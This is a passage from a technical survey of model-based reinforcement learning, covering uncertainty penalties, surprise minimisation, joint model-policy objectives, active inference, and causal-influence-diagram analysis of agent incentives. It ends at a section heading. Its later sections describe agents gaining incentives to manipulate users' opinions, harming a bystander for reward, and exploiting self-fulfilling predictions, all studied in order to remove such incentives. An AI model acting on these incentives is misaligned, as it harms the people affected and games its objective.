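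The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in such methods as typically epistemic and measured by disagreement, which fits some of MOPO's successors but not MOPO itself. Yu and colleagues write that they wanted to capture both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and their formula doesn't measure disagreement. If five models predicted that a ball would stop after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, MOPO's measure would be only 0.1. The penalty would be smaller than for a coin toss, even though the predictions differ by up to 4 metres.

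The penalty still worked well in experiments. On 11 of 12 datasets from simulated robots, MOPO did better than Model-Based Policy Optimization, the algorithm it builds on. For example, it scored 67.5 against 49.8 on data from a one-legged robot that was still learning (an expert scores 100), although results varied widely between runs. The exception was a dataset for the same robot that included expert behaviour, where MOPO scored 23.7 against 56.0. The simulators have little randomness, so these results can't show how much the penalty would reduce performance in a noisy world.

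The penalty still allowed the agent to go beyond familiar behaviour. In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle of 30 degrees, using recordings of robots that had learned to run straight ahead. MOPO scored 2,531, more than the best recorded run (2,312), while the version without a penalty scored 14.

MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, instead ends the imagined episode when $u(s,a)$ exceeds a threshold. If a reward of 5 lay beyond three uncertain steps, each with a penalty of 0.5, a MOPO agent would accept the total penalty of 1.5 to reach it. A MOReL agent's episode would end at the first step if that step's uncertainty was over the threshold.

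*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO for real robots and penalises epistemic uncertainty, which should spare them an aversion to noise. *Dream-MPC*, the planner that improves a few action sequences by following gradients through the world model, also includes an uncertainty term. It subtracts $0.01\,u$ from the objective at each step, with

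$$u=\mathrm{mean}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M)\cdot\mathrm{std}(\hat q_1,\dots,\hat q_M),$$

where the $\hat q_i$ are several critics' estimates of future reward. This measures how uncertain the agent is about value, not how badly the model predicts. If both faces of the coin are worth the same and the critics have learned this, $u$ is zero. The formula also assumes that values are positive. If the critics' average is $-10$ and their spread is 2, $u$ is $-20$, and the penalty turns into a bonus of 0.2.

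The benefit of this term is unclear. Removing it from a trained agent slightly lowered the score for humanoid running, from 531 to 524, but raised the success rate for pressing a button from 67% to 100%. Adding it to TD-MPC2's original planner made results worse in all three groups of tasks. The *Dream-MPC* experiments suggest that it matters more when the planner also collects the training data.

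### Penalising surprise

SMiRL, by Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, comes closest to an agent that wants a predictable world. The idea draws on the free-energy principle, a theory of how organisms keep themselves in order that also underlies active inference. The reward is

$$r_t=\ln p_{t-1}(s_t),$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is a model of how often each state has occurred so far in the episode. Familiar states give a high reward and unusual ones a low reward.

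With no other reward, SMiRL learned to play Tetris almost perfectly. Blocks keep falling whatever the agent does, so it can keep the board looking the same only by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training the agent no longer lost, matching an agent trained to avoid losing. Curious agents instead built ever more varied piles of blocks while their scores fell. SMiRL agents also learned to dodge fireballs in Doom, and a simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge.

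Berseth and colleagues chose these environments because disruptions occur even if the agent does nothing. In a static environment, a SMiRL agent could avoid surprise by doing nothing. Avoiding surprise sometimes requires moving, though. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent learned to pass through surprising states early on to reach a safe room, but it found the room only with the help of a novelty bonus. The two rewards can work together because SMiRL compares a state with the current episode, while novelty bonuses compare it with everything the agent has experienced.

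SMiRL's model describes how common each state is, not what follows from an action, so its reward isn't a world model's prediction loss with the sign reversed. If a lamp alternates between on and off, a world model soon predicts it perfectly, but SMiRL's model gives each state a probability of one half. The lamp is then as surprising as a coin toss, and the agent would prefer one that never changes.

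| Measure | Familiar coin toss | Familiar alternating lamp | Room the agent has never entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (nats) | 0.693 | 0 | usually high |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | usually high |
| MOPO's predicted spread | 0.5 | 0 | may be high or low |
| SMiRL's surprise (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 | high at first |

A designer can also add SMiRL's reward to a task reward, with a weight $\alpha$. This sped up learning in tasks where surprise usually means failure, such as walking without falling over. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied the same combination to energy pricing and found that a weight of about 0.12 worked best. Energy use in the simulation became steadier, which SMiRL's reward encourages, but customers may not have wanted this.

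### Why a stop-gradient doesn't remove the incentive

Reinforce, which trains DreamerV3's actor, uses only the value of the return, and a stop-gradient leaves that value unchanged. With $R$ for the total task reward and $U$ for the total of the model-derived term,

$$\mathbb E\big[(R-\beta\,\mathrm{SG}\{U\})\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb E\big[(R-\beta\,U)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta\big].$$

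With a penalty of $\beta=0.5$ in the two-room example, the slope of the objective in $q$ is $-0.2+0.347=0.147$ with or without the stop-gradient, so the agent learns to enter the quiet room either way. DreamerV3's actor loss already has a stop-gradient around the whole return, so adding another inside it would have no effect.

The first Dreamer trains its actor with gradients through the model, so a stop-gradient around $u_t$ would block part of the signal. But the critic also learns from returns that include $u_t$, so its estimates are higher for states that lead to large bonuses, and the actor can still follow the critic's gradient towards those states. Similarly, a stop-gradient around the uncertainty term in *Dream-MPC* would keep the term from adjusting each action sequence, but the planner would still use it to choose between sequences.

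The stop-gradients in curious agents serve a different purpose, which is to protect the world model. *InDRiVE* blocks gradients from its disagreement networks into the world model, so that training those networks doesn't reshape the latent states. Liu and colleagues block the policy's gradients from reaching the layers that the model and policy share. Otherwise, the world model could learn to make bad predictions that increase the bonus. But in both agents, the policy is still trained to seek error or disagreement, because these increase its reward.

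### When an added reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a condition in 1999 under which a designer can add a reward without changing which policy is best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as the classical guarantee in the field. The designer gives each state $s$ a fixed number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and the added reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is

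$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, everything between the first and last state cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends only on where the agent started, so it adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change the policies' ranking.

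For example, a designer could give the noisy room a potential of 5 and everything else a potential of 0. With $\gamma=1$, the agent gets 5 on entering the room and loses 5 when the episode ends, so the visit is still worth 1.2. An error bonus also rewards the agent for entering, but it is never subtracted later. On a walk that returns to its starting point, potential-based rewards add up to zero, while error bonuses add up to a positive number if anything on the way was hard to predict. An agent could therefore walk past the noisy television repeatedly and collect the bonus each time. The classical guarantee also requires a fixed potential, whereas the model's error changes as the model learns.

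A designer could meet the condition by measuring the model's error in each state once and using those fixed values as the potential. The agent would gain reward for entering a room the model predicts poorly and lose it on leaving. This might change the order in which the agent tries things, but it would not change which policy is best.

A bonus can fail the condition without doing lasting harm. If the rewards are swapped and the networks' initial disagreement about the coin is 0.1, a disagreement bonus with a weight of 3 makes the noisy room worth $1.0+0.3=1.3$, so the agent goes there instead of to the quiet room. Its visits supply data that brings the networks into agreement, and once their disagreement falls below about 0.067, the agent returns to the quiet room.

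A penalty on the same disagreement doesn't correct itself. With the original rewards, the penalty lowers the noisy room's value to $1.2-0.3=0.9$, so the agent stays in the quiet room, where it gets 1.0. It never collects the tosses that would bring the networks into agreement, so the penalty stays at 0.3. The agent avoids the coin as it would if noise itself were penalized, even though disagreement measures only the networks' ignorance.

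## Objectives that train the model and the policy together

The bonuses and penalties in the previous section changed the policy's reward, but the world model still trained on its own prediction loss. Some researchers have derived a single objective for both. Decoupled training uses only two of the four derivatives in the first section's table. A joint objective uses all four, so the policy can raise the objective by going where the model is accurate, and the model can raise it by predicting more reward.

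### A lower bound on the real return

In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) cite model exploitation as a reason to use a joint objective. They wanted a score that the agent can compute inside its model and that never exceeds the agent's real return.

Write $p$ for the real environment's probabilities, $q$ for the model's, and $R(\tau)$ for the return of an episode $\tau$, which must be positive. Then

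$$\ln\mathbb E_{p}[R(\tau)]=\ln\mathbb E_{q}\Big[\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}R(\tau)\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{q}\big[\ln R(\tau)+\ln p(\tau)-\ln q(\tau)\big].$$

The first step reweights the model's episodes by how likely they really are. The second is Jensen's inequality, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The same policy acts in both worlds, so its probabilities cancel and only the dynamics remain in the ratio. One more step, which deals with discounting, gives the policy a new reward at each time step:

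$$\tilde r=(1-\gamma)\ln r(s,a)+\ln\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)}+\text{constant}.$$

The ratio term, averaged over the model's predictions, is zero where the model matches reality and negative everywhere else. The policy therefore loses reward when it goes where the model is wrong. The bound holds for any model and any policy, so a false prediction can't raise the score above the logarithm of the real return.

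The agent doesn't know the true dynamics $p$, so Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish recorded transitions from generated ones, and use its output to estimate the ratio of their probabilities under $p$ and the model. The guarantee fails if the classifier is not optimal. The model trains on the same objective as the policy, which rewards it for generating transitions that the classifier mistakes for recorded ones and for reaching valuable states. The optimal model is therefore optimistic, with $q^*(\tau)\propto p(\tau)R(\tau)$.

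### The noisy room under this bound

In the two-room example, each episode contains one choice, so a room's score is the model's average of $\ln r+\ln p-\ln q$. A perfect model of the coin gives each face its true probability of one half, so $\ln p$ and $\ln q$ cancel and the coin's randomness does not affect the score. The noisy room scores $\ln 1.2\approx 0.18$ and the quiet room scores $\ln 1.0=0$, so the agent goes to the noisy room.

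If the model wrongly gives heads a probability of 0.9, the ratio term averages −0.37 and the noisy room's score falls to −0.19. The agent now prefers the quiet room and, as with a penalty for disagreement, collects no new tosses that could correct the model.

The logarithm causes another problem if the reward depends on the coin. Suppose the reward is 2.3 for heads and 0.1 for tails, which still averages 1.2. With an accurate model, the noisy room scores the average of $\ln 2.3$ and $\ln 0.1$, or −0.73, so the agent avoids it. But the model that maximises the joint objective gives heads a probability of 0.96. This raises the predicted reward, the ratio term subtracts a penalty for the false probabilities, and the total is exactly $\ln 1.2$. The agent therefore needs this inaccurate model to rank the rooms correctly.

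An earlier joint method, VMBPO, leaves out the logarithm and maximises an upper bound, which favours variable returns. Eysenbach and colleagues compared VMBPO with their own method in a small test where one state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. The VMBPO agent headed for the windy state and received less reward than the agent trained with their method.

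### Tests of the ratio term

The clearest evidence for the ratio term comes from a maze experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues. They forced the model to make the same predictions throughout each block of nine squares, which made it too coarse to represent the walls. The policy trained with the ratio term kept away from squares near the walls and reached the goal, while the one trained without it ran into a wall and never got there.

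More data would not have helped this model, because it had no way to represent the walls. Its policy would always lose reward near them, so the objective isn't value-neutral when the model is too small to represent its environment. Avoiding walls was useful in the maze, but it could also keep an agent from a much better goal that it could reach only by moving along a wall.

In another maze, where moves were random but the model could represent every square, removing the term made little difference and may have helped slightly. On a robot drawer-opening task, including it made performance much worse. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the term is the exact opposite of a curiosity bonus, so it discourages exploration.

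They therefore left it out of the policy's reward in their main robot experiments. This version, MnM-approx, roughly matched Model-Based Policy Optimization on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four tasks with a robotic claw. The results support the new way of training the model, but they provide little evidence about whether to reward the policy for going where the model is accurate, because this policy received no such reward.

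### The same idea with latent states

Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022), in *Simplifying Model-based RL*, extend the bound to agents that predict latent states. Their method, Aligned Latent Models (ALM), jointly trains an encoder $e(z\mid s)$, a latent model $m(z'\mid z,a)$ and a policy, using the reward

$$\tilde r=(1-\gamma)\ln r(s,a)+\ln e(z'\mid s')-\ln m(z'\mid z,a).$$

Objectives that train the model and the policy together are explicitly meant to produce a policy that visits only states where the model is accurate. They are also meant to produce latent states that are both predictable and useful for the task.

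This reward can penalise the coin even when the model is as good as possible, because it compares a prediction made before the toss with an encoding made after it. Suppose the encoder gives the code for the correct face a probability of 0.99. The best latent model gives each code a probability of one half, so the last two terms average −1.61. The noisy room's score falls from 0.18 to −1.43, and the agent chooses the quiet room.

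The encoder can remove this penalty by leaving the coin out of the encoding. The prediction then matches the encoding, and the agent returns to the noisy room. This is harmless if the reward is the same for both faces, but not if the agent has to name the face to get its reward, as in the earlier Dreamer example.

The working version of ALM is milder. It gives the last two terms a weight of 0.1 and drops the logarithm of the reward, which slightly improved results, but the objective may no longer be a lower bound. It also estimates the two terms with a classifier that receives the codes but not the coin. If the latent model produced each code half the time, the classifier could not distinguish its predictions from real codes, and the penalty would vanish. But ALM's latent model can predict only a single cluster of codes. If the encoder records heads as $+1$ and tails as $-1$, training would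 centre the prediction near 0, which the classifier could easily distinguish from the real codes, so some aversion to the coin would probably remain.

ALM learned quickly, scoring 5,306 after 200,000 steps on a simplified humanoid task. The most similar earlier method, which trains its parts on separate objectives, scored 501 at the same point. The two methods also differ in architecture, so the joint objective may not explain the whole difference in score.

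In ablations, removing the divergence from the training of the encoder and latent model hurt performance the most. Removing the classifier term from the policy's reward made learning less stable, especially on two walking tasks. So rewarding the policy for staying where the model is accurate helped, but less than training the latent states to be predictable. The low weight may be one reason the term helped here and hurt on the drawer task.

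### Active inference and free energy

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience associated mainly with Karl Friston, makes the much broader claim that perception and action both reduce a quantity called free energy. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise, which here means the negative log probability that the agent's model assigns to an observation.

Let $o$ be the observation, $x$ the hidden state of the world and $Q(x\mid o)$ the agent's belief about that state. From here on, $p$ is the agent's model instead of the real environment. The variational free energy is

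$$F=\mathbb E_{Q}\big[\ln Q(x\mid o)-\ln p(o,x)\big]=-\ln p(o)+\mathrm{KL}\big[Q(x\mid o)\,\|\,p(x\mid o)\big].$$

Perception lowers the second term by improving the belief, and action can lower the first by changing what the agent observes. An agent that acted to lower the first term would follow the derivative of prediction loss with respect to the policy, which decoupled training ignores.

An agent that plans ahead doesn't yet know what it will observe, so it minimises the expected free energy of each plan $\pi$. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write this as

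$$G(\pi)=-\mathbb E\big[\ln\tilde p(o)\big]-\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}\big[Q(x\mid o)\,\|\,Q(x\mid\pi)\big].$$

The distribution $\tilde p(o)$ takes the place of a reward by giving high probability to the observations the agent prefers. A robot that should keep its battery charged would give a high probability to a battery reading of 90%. The last term is the information the agent expects to gain, measured by how much the observation would change its belief. Because this term is subtracted, more informative plans score better. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) likewise describes expected free energy in terms of expected value and expected information gain.

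### The dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that agents that act to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. In the paper's dialogue, Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model as well as its surroundings. Evolution has equipped most animals to expect a varied environment, so they would find a dark room surprising and leave, whereas cave animals expect darkness and stay.

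*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the same answer and calls the problem a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". One of its examples of a built-in expectation is an aversion to dehydration.

Thornton, the information theorist, still objects that the theory can accommodate any behaviour if it allows any built-in expectations, but predicts that animals will sit in the dark if it allows none. Clark, the philosopher, likes much of the theory but shares the worry that it is too accommodating.

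This is a serious problem for a theory meant to explain behaviour, but less so for an engineer, who has to specify what an agent should want anyway. For the engineer, built-in expectations are another way to write a reward function. Friston's reply protects an agent only if those expectations stay fixed while its world model learns from experience. An agent that took its preferences from its world model could enter a dark room, learn to predict darkness and stay there. SMiRL, whose expectations come only from the current episode, has this weakness in a static environment.

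### Where the exploratory term comes from

Built-in expectations may explain why an agent leaves the dark room, but they don't explain why it would explore. *The Problems with Prediction* treats exploration as a separate part of the objection. Expected free energy accounts for exploration through its information term, which supporters have argued follows naturally from minimising free energy.

Millidge and colleagues tested that argument by extending variational free energy into the future as directly as they could. They call the result the free energy of the future, and it differs from expected free energy in one place:

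$$G_{\text{future}}=\mathbb E\big[\ln Q(x\mid o)-\ln\tilde p(o,x)\big],\qquad G=\mathbb E\big[\ln Q(x\mid\pi)-\ln\tilde p(o,x)\big].$$

$G_{\text{future}}$ uses the belief that the agent would hold after the observation, and $G$ uses its belief beforehand, so subtracting $G$ from $G_{\text{future}}$ leaves exactly the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the exploratory term in $G$ is there by construction. When they expand $G_{\text{future}}$, the direct extension, information gain appears as a term to be minimized, so they say that $G_{\text{future}}$ discourages exploration.

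That last step depends on how the preferences enter the objective. If they concern only observations and the agent's beliefs are exact, the direct extension reduces to $-\mathbb E[\ln\tilde p(o)]$, which neither penalises nor rewards information. In both cases, minimising free energy doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to explore.

As an alternative, Millidge and colleagues propose the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. It keeps the information term and becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known. Unlike expected free energy, it can therefore be used for both perception and planning.

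The three quantities score the noisy room differently (lower is better). Suppose the agent's preferences give the lamp a probability of 0.45 and the coin 0.55, split equally between heads and tails. The designer can treat the coin's face as part of the hidden state, which the agent tries to learn, or as sensor noise.

| Quantity minimised | Quiet room | Noisy room, face is a hidden state | Noisy room, face is sensor noise |
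|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.80 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Expected free energy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With expected free energy, the agent's choice of room depends on whether the coin's face is modelled as a hidden state or as sensor noise, a decision independent of the agent's preferences. If the face is a hidden state, every toss provides 0.69 nats of information, however familiar the coin is, so the agent is vulnerable to the noisy-television problem. If the face is sensor noise, a toss provides no information, and the agent avoids the coin even though its preferences favour the noisy room.

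*On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) calls the second effect ambiguity, the randomness that remains in observations when the agent knows the state. It also describes a novelty term for information about the model's parameters. This term should shrink as the coin becomes familiar. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) concludes that active inference favours observations that are "both informative and predictable", which makes the agent risk-averse when rewards are random.

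The free energy of the expected future removes the penalty for sensor noise by adding a term that favours unpredictable observations. In this example, the term exactly cancels the ambiguity, so the agent chooses the noisy room under either description.

A more recent agent, *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), plans with a version of expected free energy that favours transitions with high uncertainty and high utility. Its exploratory term measures the entropy of the agent's predicted states. Entropy doesn't distinguish the agent's ignorance from randomness in the environment, so if the coin's face is one of those states, even a familiar coin would keep attracting the agent.

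### Matching a target distribution

Hafner and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, also start from the free-energy principle, but they use one objective for representations and actions. They compare the actual distribution of states and inputs, $A$, with a target distribution, $T$, that the designer specifies:

$$\min\ \mathrm{KL}\big[A(x,o)\,\|\,T(x,o)\big].$$

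*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains how this formula covers both perception and action. The agent can't change inputs it has already received, so it can only improve its representation of them. But its actions change future inputs, so the same divergence becomes a control objective for those inputs.

*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) shows that this joint divergence is an upper bound on the divergence between the actual and target observations alone. Reducing it therefore also limits how far the agent's observations can diverge from the target.

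Matching a distribution is different from seeking its most probable outcome. With the target above, the best policy visits the quiet room in 45% of episodes and the noisy room in 55%, because the observations then match the target exactly. Hafner and colleagues expect that, if some parts of the environment are noisier than others, such agents will occupy a wider range of situations than agents that maximise the probability of their inputs.

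This removes the pull towards a dark room only if the target doesn't describe one. A designer who wants as much reward as possible also has to choose the target carefully, because an agent that matches the 45% target gives up 0.2 of reward on every visit to the quiet room, as its objective requires.

### Bending the model towards reward

*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy's objective influence the world model. The policy still trains only on predicted reward, but the world model also learns to predict higher rewards. The model's update uses the derivative of $J$ with respect to $\phi$, which decoupled training ignores.

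Their reason is the problem of the robot that avoids the garage because of a false forecast, and so never collects the data to correct it. Control theorists call this the closed-loop identification problem. In 1982, Kumar and Becker proposed choosing the model that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\max_\pi J(p,\pi)+\frac1t\sum_{\tau<t}\ln p(s_{\tau+1}\mid s_\tau,a_\tau),$$

where $t$ counts the recorded steps. The first term favours models in which high rewards are possible, and the second favours models that fit the data. The weight $\alpha(t)$ has to shrink towards zero, while $t\,\alpha(t)$ grows without limit.

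Suppose a door opens 60% of the time and leads to a reward of 2, while staying put gives a reward of 1. A robot has tried the door twice and found it locked both times. The best-fitting model gives the door no chance of opening, so the robot never tries again. Under Kumar and Becker's rule, the robot switches to an optimistic model once $t\,\alpha(t)$ passes about 5.4. That model gives the door an 81% chance of opening, for an expected reward of 1.63, so the robot tries again. If it keeps finding the door locked, the failures accumulate in the second term and eventually outweigh the optimism.

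Mete and colleagues apply this rule to DreamerV3 by adding a loss on imagined rollouts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{opt}}=-\alpha\sum_\ell A_\ell\ln p_\phi(z_{\ell+1}\mid h_{\ell+1})-\eta\sum_\ell \mathrm H\big[p_\phi(\cdot\mid h_{\ell+1})\big].$$

$A_\ell$ measures how far the imagined return exceeds the critic's prediction, on the scale that DreamerV3's actor uses. The formula is the actor's loss with the model's next codes in place of the actor's actions. If a ball bounces towards the goal in one imagined rollout and the return exceeds the critic's estimate, training makes that bounce slightly more likely. The last term keeps the model's predictions from becoming too certain.

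The bias is small, with $\alpha=0.0001$. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 led to poor performance on a test task. Mete and colleagues keep $\alpha$ constant in their main experiments, so the 1982 convergence result doesn't apply to those experiments, and the optimism never fades completely.

Their main result is on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%, the optimistic agent averaged 153% and DreamerV3 97%. But two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 points gained. In Krull, the optimistic agent's mean score was roughly double DreamerV3's, but its median was lower (7,215 versus 8,955), so a few exceptional runs must have raised the mean. The optimistic agent had the higher mean in 14 of the 26 games and the lower in 11.

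The evidence is better on tasks with rare rewards, where the method should help most. The optimistic agent outperformed DreamerV3 on sparse-reward versions of two balancing tasks. In a longer run on the exploration game Private Eye, it scored nearly twice as much as DreamerV3. On Montezuma's Revenge, another hard exploration game, it reached the same score as DreamerV3 with less experience.

This kind of optimism depends on new experience to correct it, so in an agent that learns only from a fixed dataset, the same loss could encourage model exploitation. This also applies to MnM-approx, which likewise trains its policy in an optimistic model without the ratio term.

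### What the designs gain by giving up neutrality

The bound in *Mismatched No More* protects against model exploitation for any model, provided that the classifier is good enough. It also reduces exploration, and Eysenbach and colleagues found that the reduction was too great for their robot tasks. ALM lacks the strict guarantee, but its latent states are easier to predict. On a running task, its model stayed accurate for about 20 steps, while a version without the divergence term became inaccurate after two.

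Active inference uses a single formula for pursuing goals and gathering information, so the designer doesn't have to add a separate curiosity bonus. But the formula can favour or penalise noise, depending on how the designer describes the world. Optimistic World Models encourages exploration without estimating uncertainty, and adds about 20% to training time on one Atari game. Of these designs, only Optimistic World Models leaves the policy's objective unchanged, so its agent may enter the noisy room because the model overestimates the reward there, but not because the coin is hard to predict.

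## What stop-gradients guarantee, and what selection between agents can undo

A joint objective explicitly rewards the policy for accurate predictions. With decoupled training, showing that the policy has no such incentive requires checking every route by which prediction loss could affect its score, and it is easy to miss one. Causal influence diagrams make this check systematic.

### A path test for incentives

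Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw a decision problem as a graph. One node is the agent's decision, another is the utility it tries to maximise, and the rest are other variables, such as a user's opinions. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable $X$ if its influence on $X$ makes a difference to its utility. Formally, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ there is a decision $d$ such that

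$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid o]\neq\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[U\mid o].$$

Here $o$ is what the agent observes before deciding, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility it would get if it made its optimal decision but $X$ took the value that $d$ would have given it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph allows this incentive exactly when it has a path of arrows from the decision through $X$ to the utility.

Their main example is a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to change those opinions. They suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts. The user's new opinions then have no arrow to the utility.

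We can treat one round of policy training in a decoupled agent as a decision, with the policy's parameters $\theta$ as the choice and the predicted return $J$ as the utility. $\theta$ affects $J$ through the imagined actions, states and rewards. It also affects the prediction loss $L$ through the agent's real actions and the recordings. But $L$ does not affect $J$ within the round, so the policy has no instrumental control incentive over the prediction loss.

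The two-room example is consistent with this. With an accurate model, the optimal policy enters the noisy room and gets 1.2. The agent would still get 1.2 if $L$ were 0, its value in the quiet room, instead of 0.693.

A model-derived reward adds an arrow from the model's error to the utility. With a penalty of 0.5 per nat of prediction loss, the optimal policy enters the quiet room and gets 1.0. If the loss there were as high as in the noisy room, the agent would get only 0.653, so it now has an incentive to influence the loss.

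Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of incentives. With a penalty of 0.1 per nat, the agent gets 1.131 in the noisy room and would get 1.2 if the loss were zero, so it has an incentive to reduce the loss, but it still prefers the noisy room. The absence of a path is more informative than the presence of one, because it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are.

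That guarantee covers a single round. The recordings also train the next version of the world model, which determines the next predicted return. Over several rounds, $\theta$ can therefore affect a later $J$ through the recordings and the model. Decoupled training doesn't credit $\theta$ with that later return, but a method that did could give the policy an incentive to influence its own training data.

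### The agent as a whole

The redesigned recommender resembles a decoupled agent, because both learn from a trained model's scores. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that if developers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to posts will change the model, and so the recommender's policy. The recommender's diagram can hide this dependence, so the paper adds nodes for the rules that govern each variable, such as how a user's opinions respond to a post.

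"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a policy with frozen weights usually isn't an agent, but the policy together with its training process is. To test whether this system prefers predictable rooms, a researcher therefore has to change how predictable a room is and then retrain the policy. The training process also includes any selection, such as when a developer trains twenty agents and keeps one.

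Applying the path test to each part of an agent separately can be misleading. In a one-step actor-critic agent, the actor is trained to maximise the critic's estimate of the reward, and the critic is trained to make that estimate accurate. The estimate depends on the action, but not on the state that actually follows. Under the test, neither part therefore has an incentive to influence that state, yet such agents do learn to change the world to get reward.

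Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) resolve this puzzle in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* by proving that a simpler diagram, with a single agent that maximises the real reward, correctly describes how the combined system behaves and responds to changes in its environment. The combined agent pursues only reward, even though the critic learns by reducing prediction error, which supports the view that a part's prediction loss need not become a goal of the whole. But the proof concerns an idealised critic and a single decision, so it doesn't cover the lasting errors that lead to model exploitation.

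### Removing a path from the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method for removing an unwanted incentive. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their method trains the agent to maximise

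$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

the return from action $a$ when the delicate variable $Z$ takes the value it would have had after a default action $\bar a$. The action can still earn reward in other ways, but not by changing $Z$.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

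If the person ends up in the river for another reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path, which raised its average return to 1.43.

Applying this method to the two rooms, with a penalty of 0.5 per nat and the prediction loss as the delicate variable, also shows what a stop-gradient leaves out.

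| Treatment of the penalty | Quiet room | Noisy room | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | 1.0 | 0.853 | Quiet |
| Penalty inside a stop-gradient | 1.0 | 0.853 | Quiet |
| Loss held at its quiet-room value | 1.0 | 1.2 | Noisy |
| Loss held at its noisy-room value | 0.653 | 0.853 | Noisy |

Holding the loss at either value restores the difference in task reward. A stop-gradient leaves both scores unchanged, so it removes the penalty's effect only on optimisers that use the blocked derivative. The penalty still affects Reinforce and planners that compare scores.

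Path-specific objectives are harder to apply than stop-gradients because they require an estimate of what would have happened after the default action. For effects that last more than one step, experiments alone generally can't provide that estimate, but a simulator can. A cruder option is to hold the delicate variable at its current value.

### Two tests for hidden incentives

A predictor can also be the decision-maker in such a diagram. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws supervised learning in two ways: the usual version, where the system's answer has no effect on the correct answer, and one where it does. For example, a trusted forecast that a share will become worthless can drive the company into bankruptcy, so a path leads from the forecast through the share price to the system's score.

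Krueger and colleagues built two small tests with such a path to find out which learning algorithms exploit it. In the first, a system repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and is penalized by the square of each error. The best guess for each is therefore zero. But if the second guess is above 0.5, the first number becomes exactly zero in the next round.

If both numbers start with a variance of 1, honest guesses have an average total loss of $1+1=2$ per round. A system that always guesses just above 0.5 for the second number has an average loss of about 1.25 on that number and zero on the first. It predicts the second number less accurately to make the first easier to predict, as in Demski's argument about supervised learning.

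As expected from that argument, the systems that Krueger and colleagues trained with gradient descent alone passed the test, because the gradient pulls the second guess back towards zero.

In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't observe.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

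Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with a discount factor of zero, so that only the current reward counted. Agents trained this way should defect, and those trained with Reinforce alone did.

Cooperation counts as a failure here because the designer wanted an agent that ignores the future and so has no reason to change its environment for later gain.

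### How selection reveals the incentive

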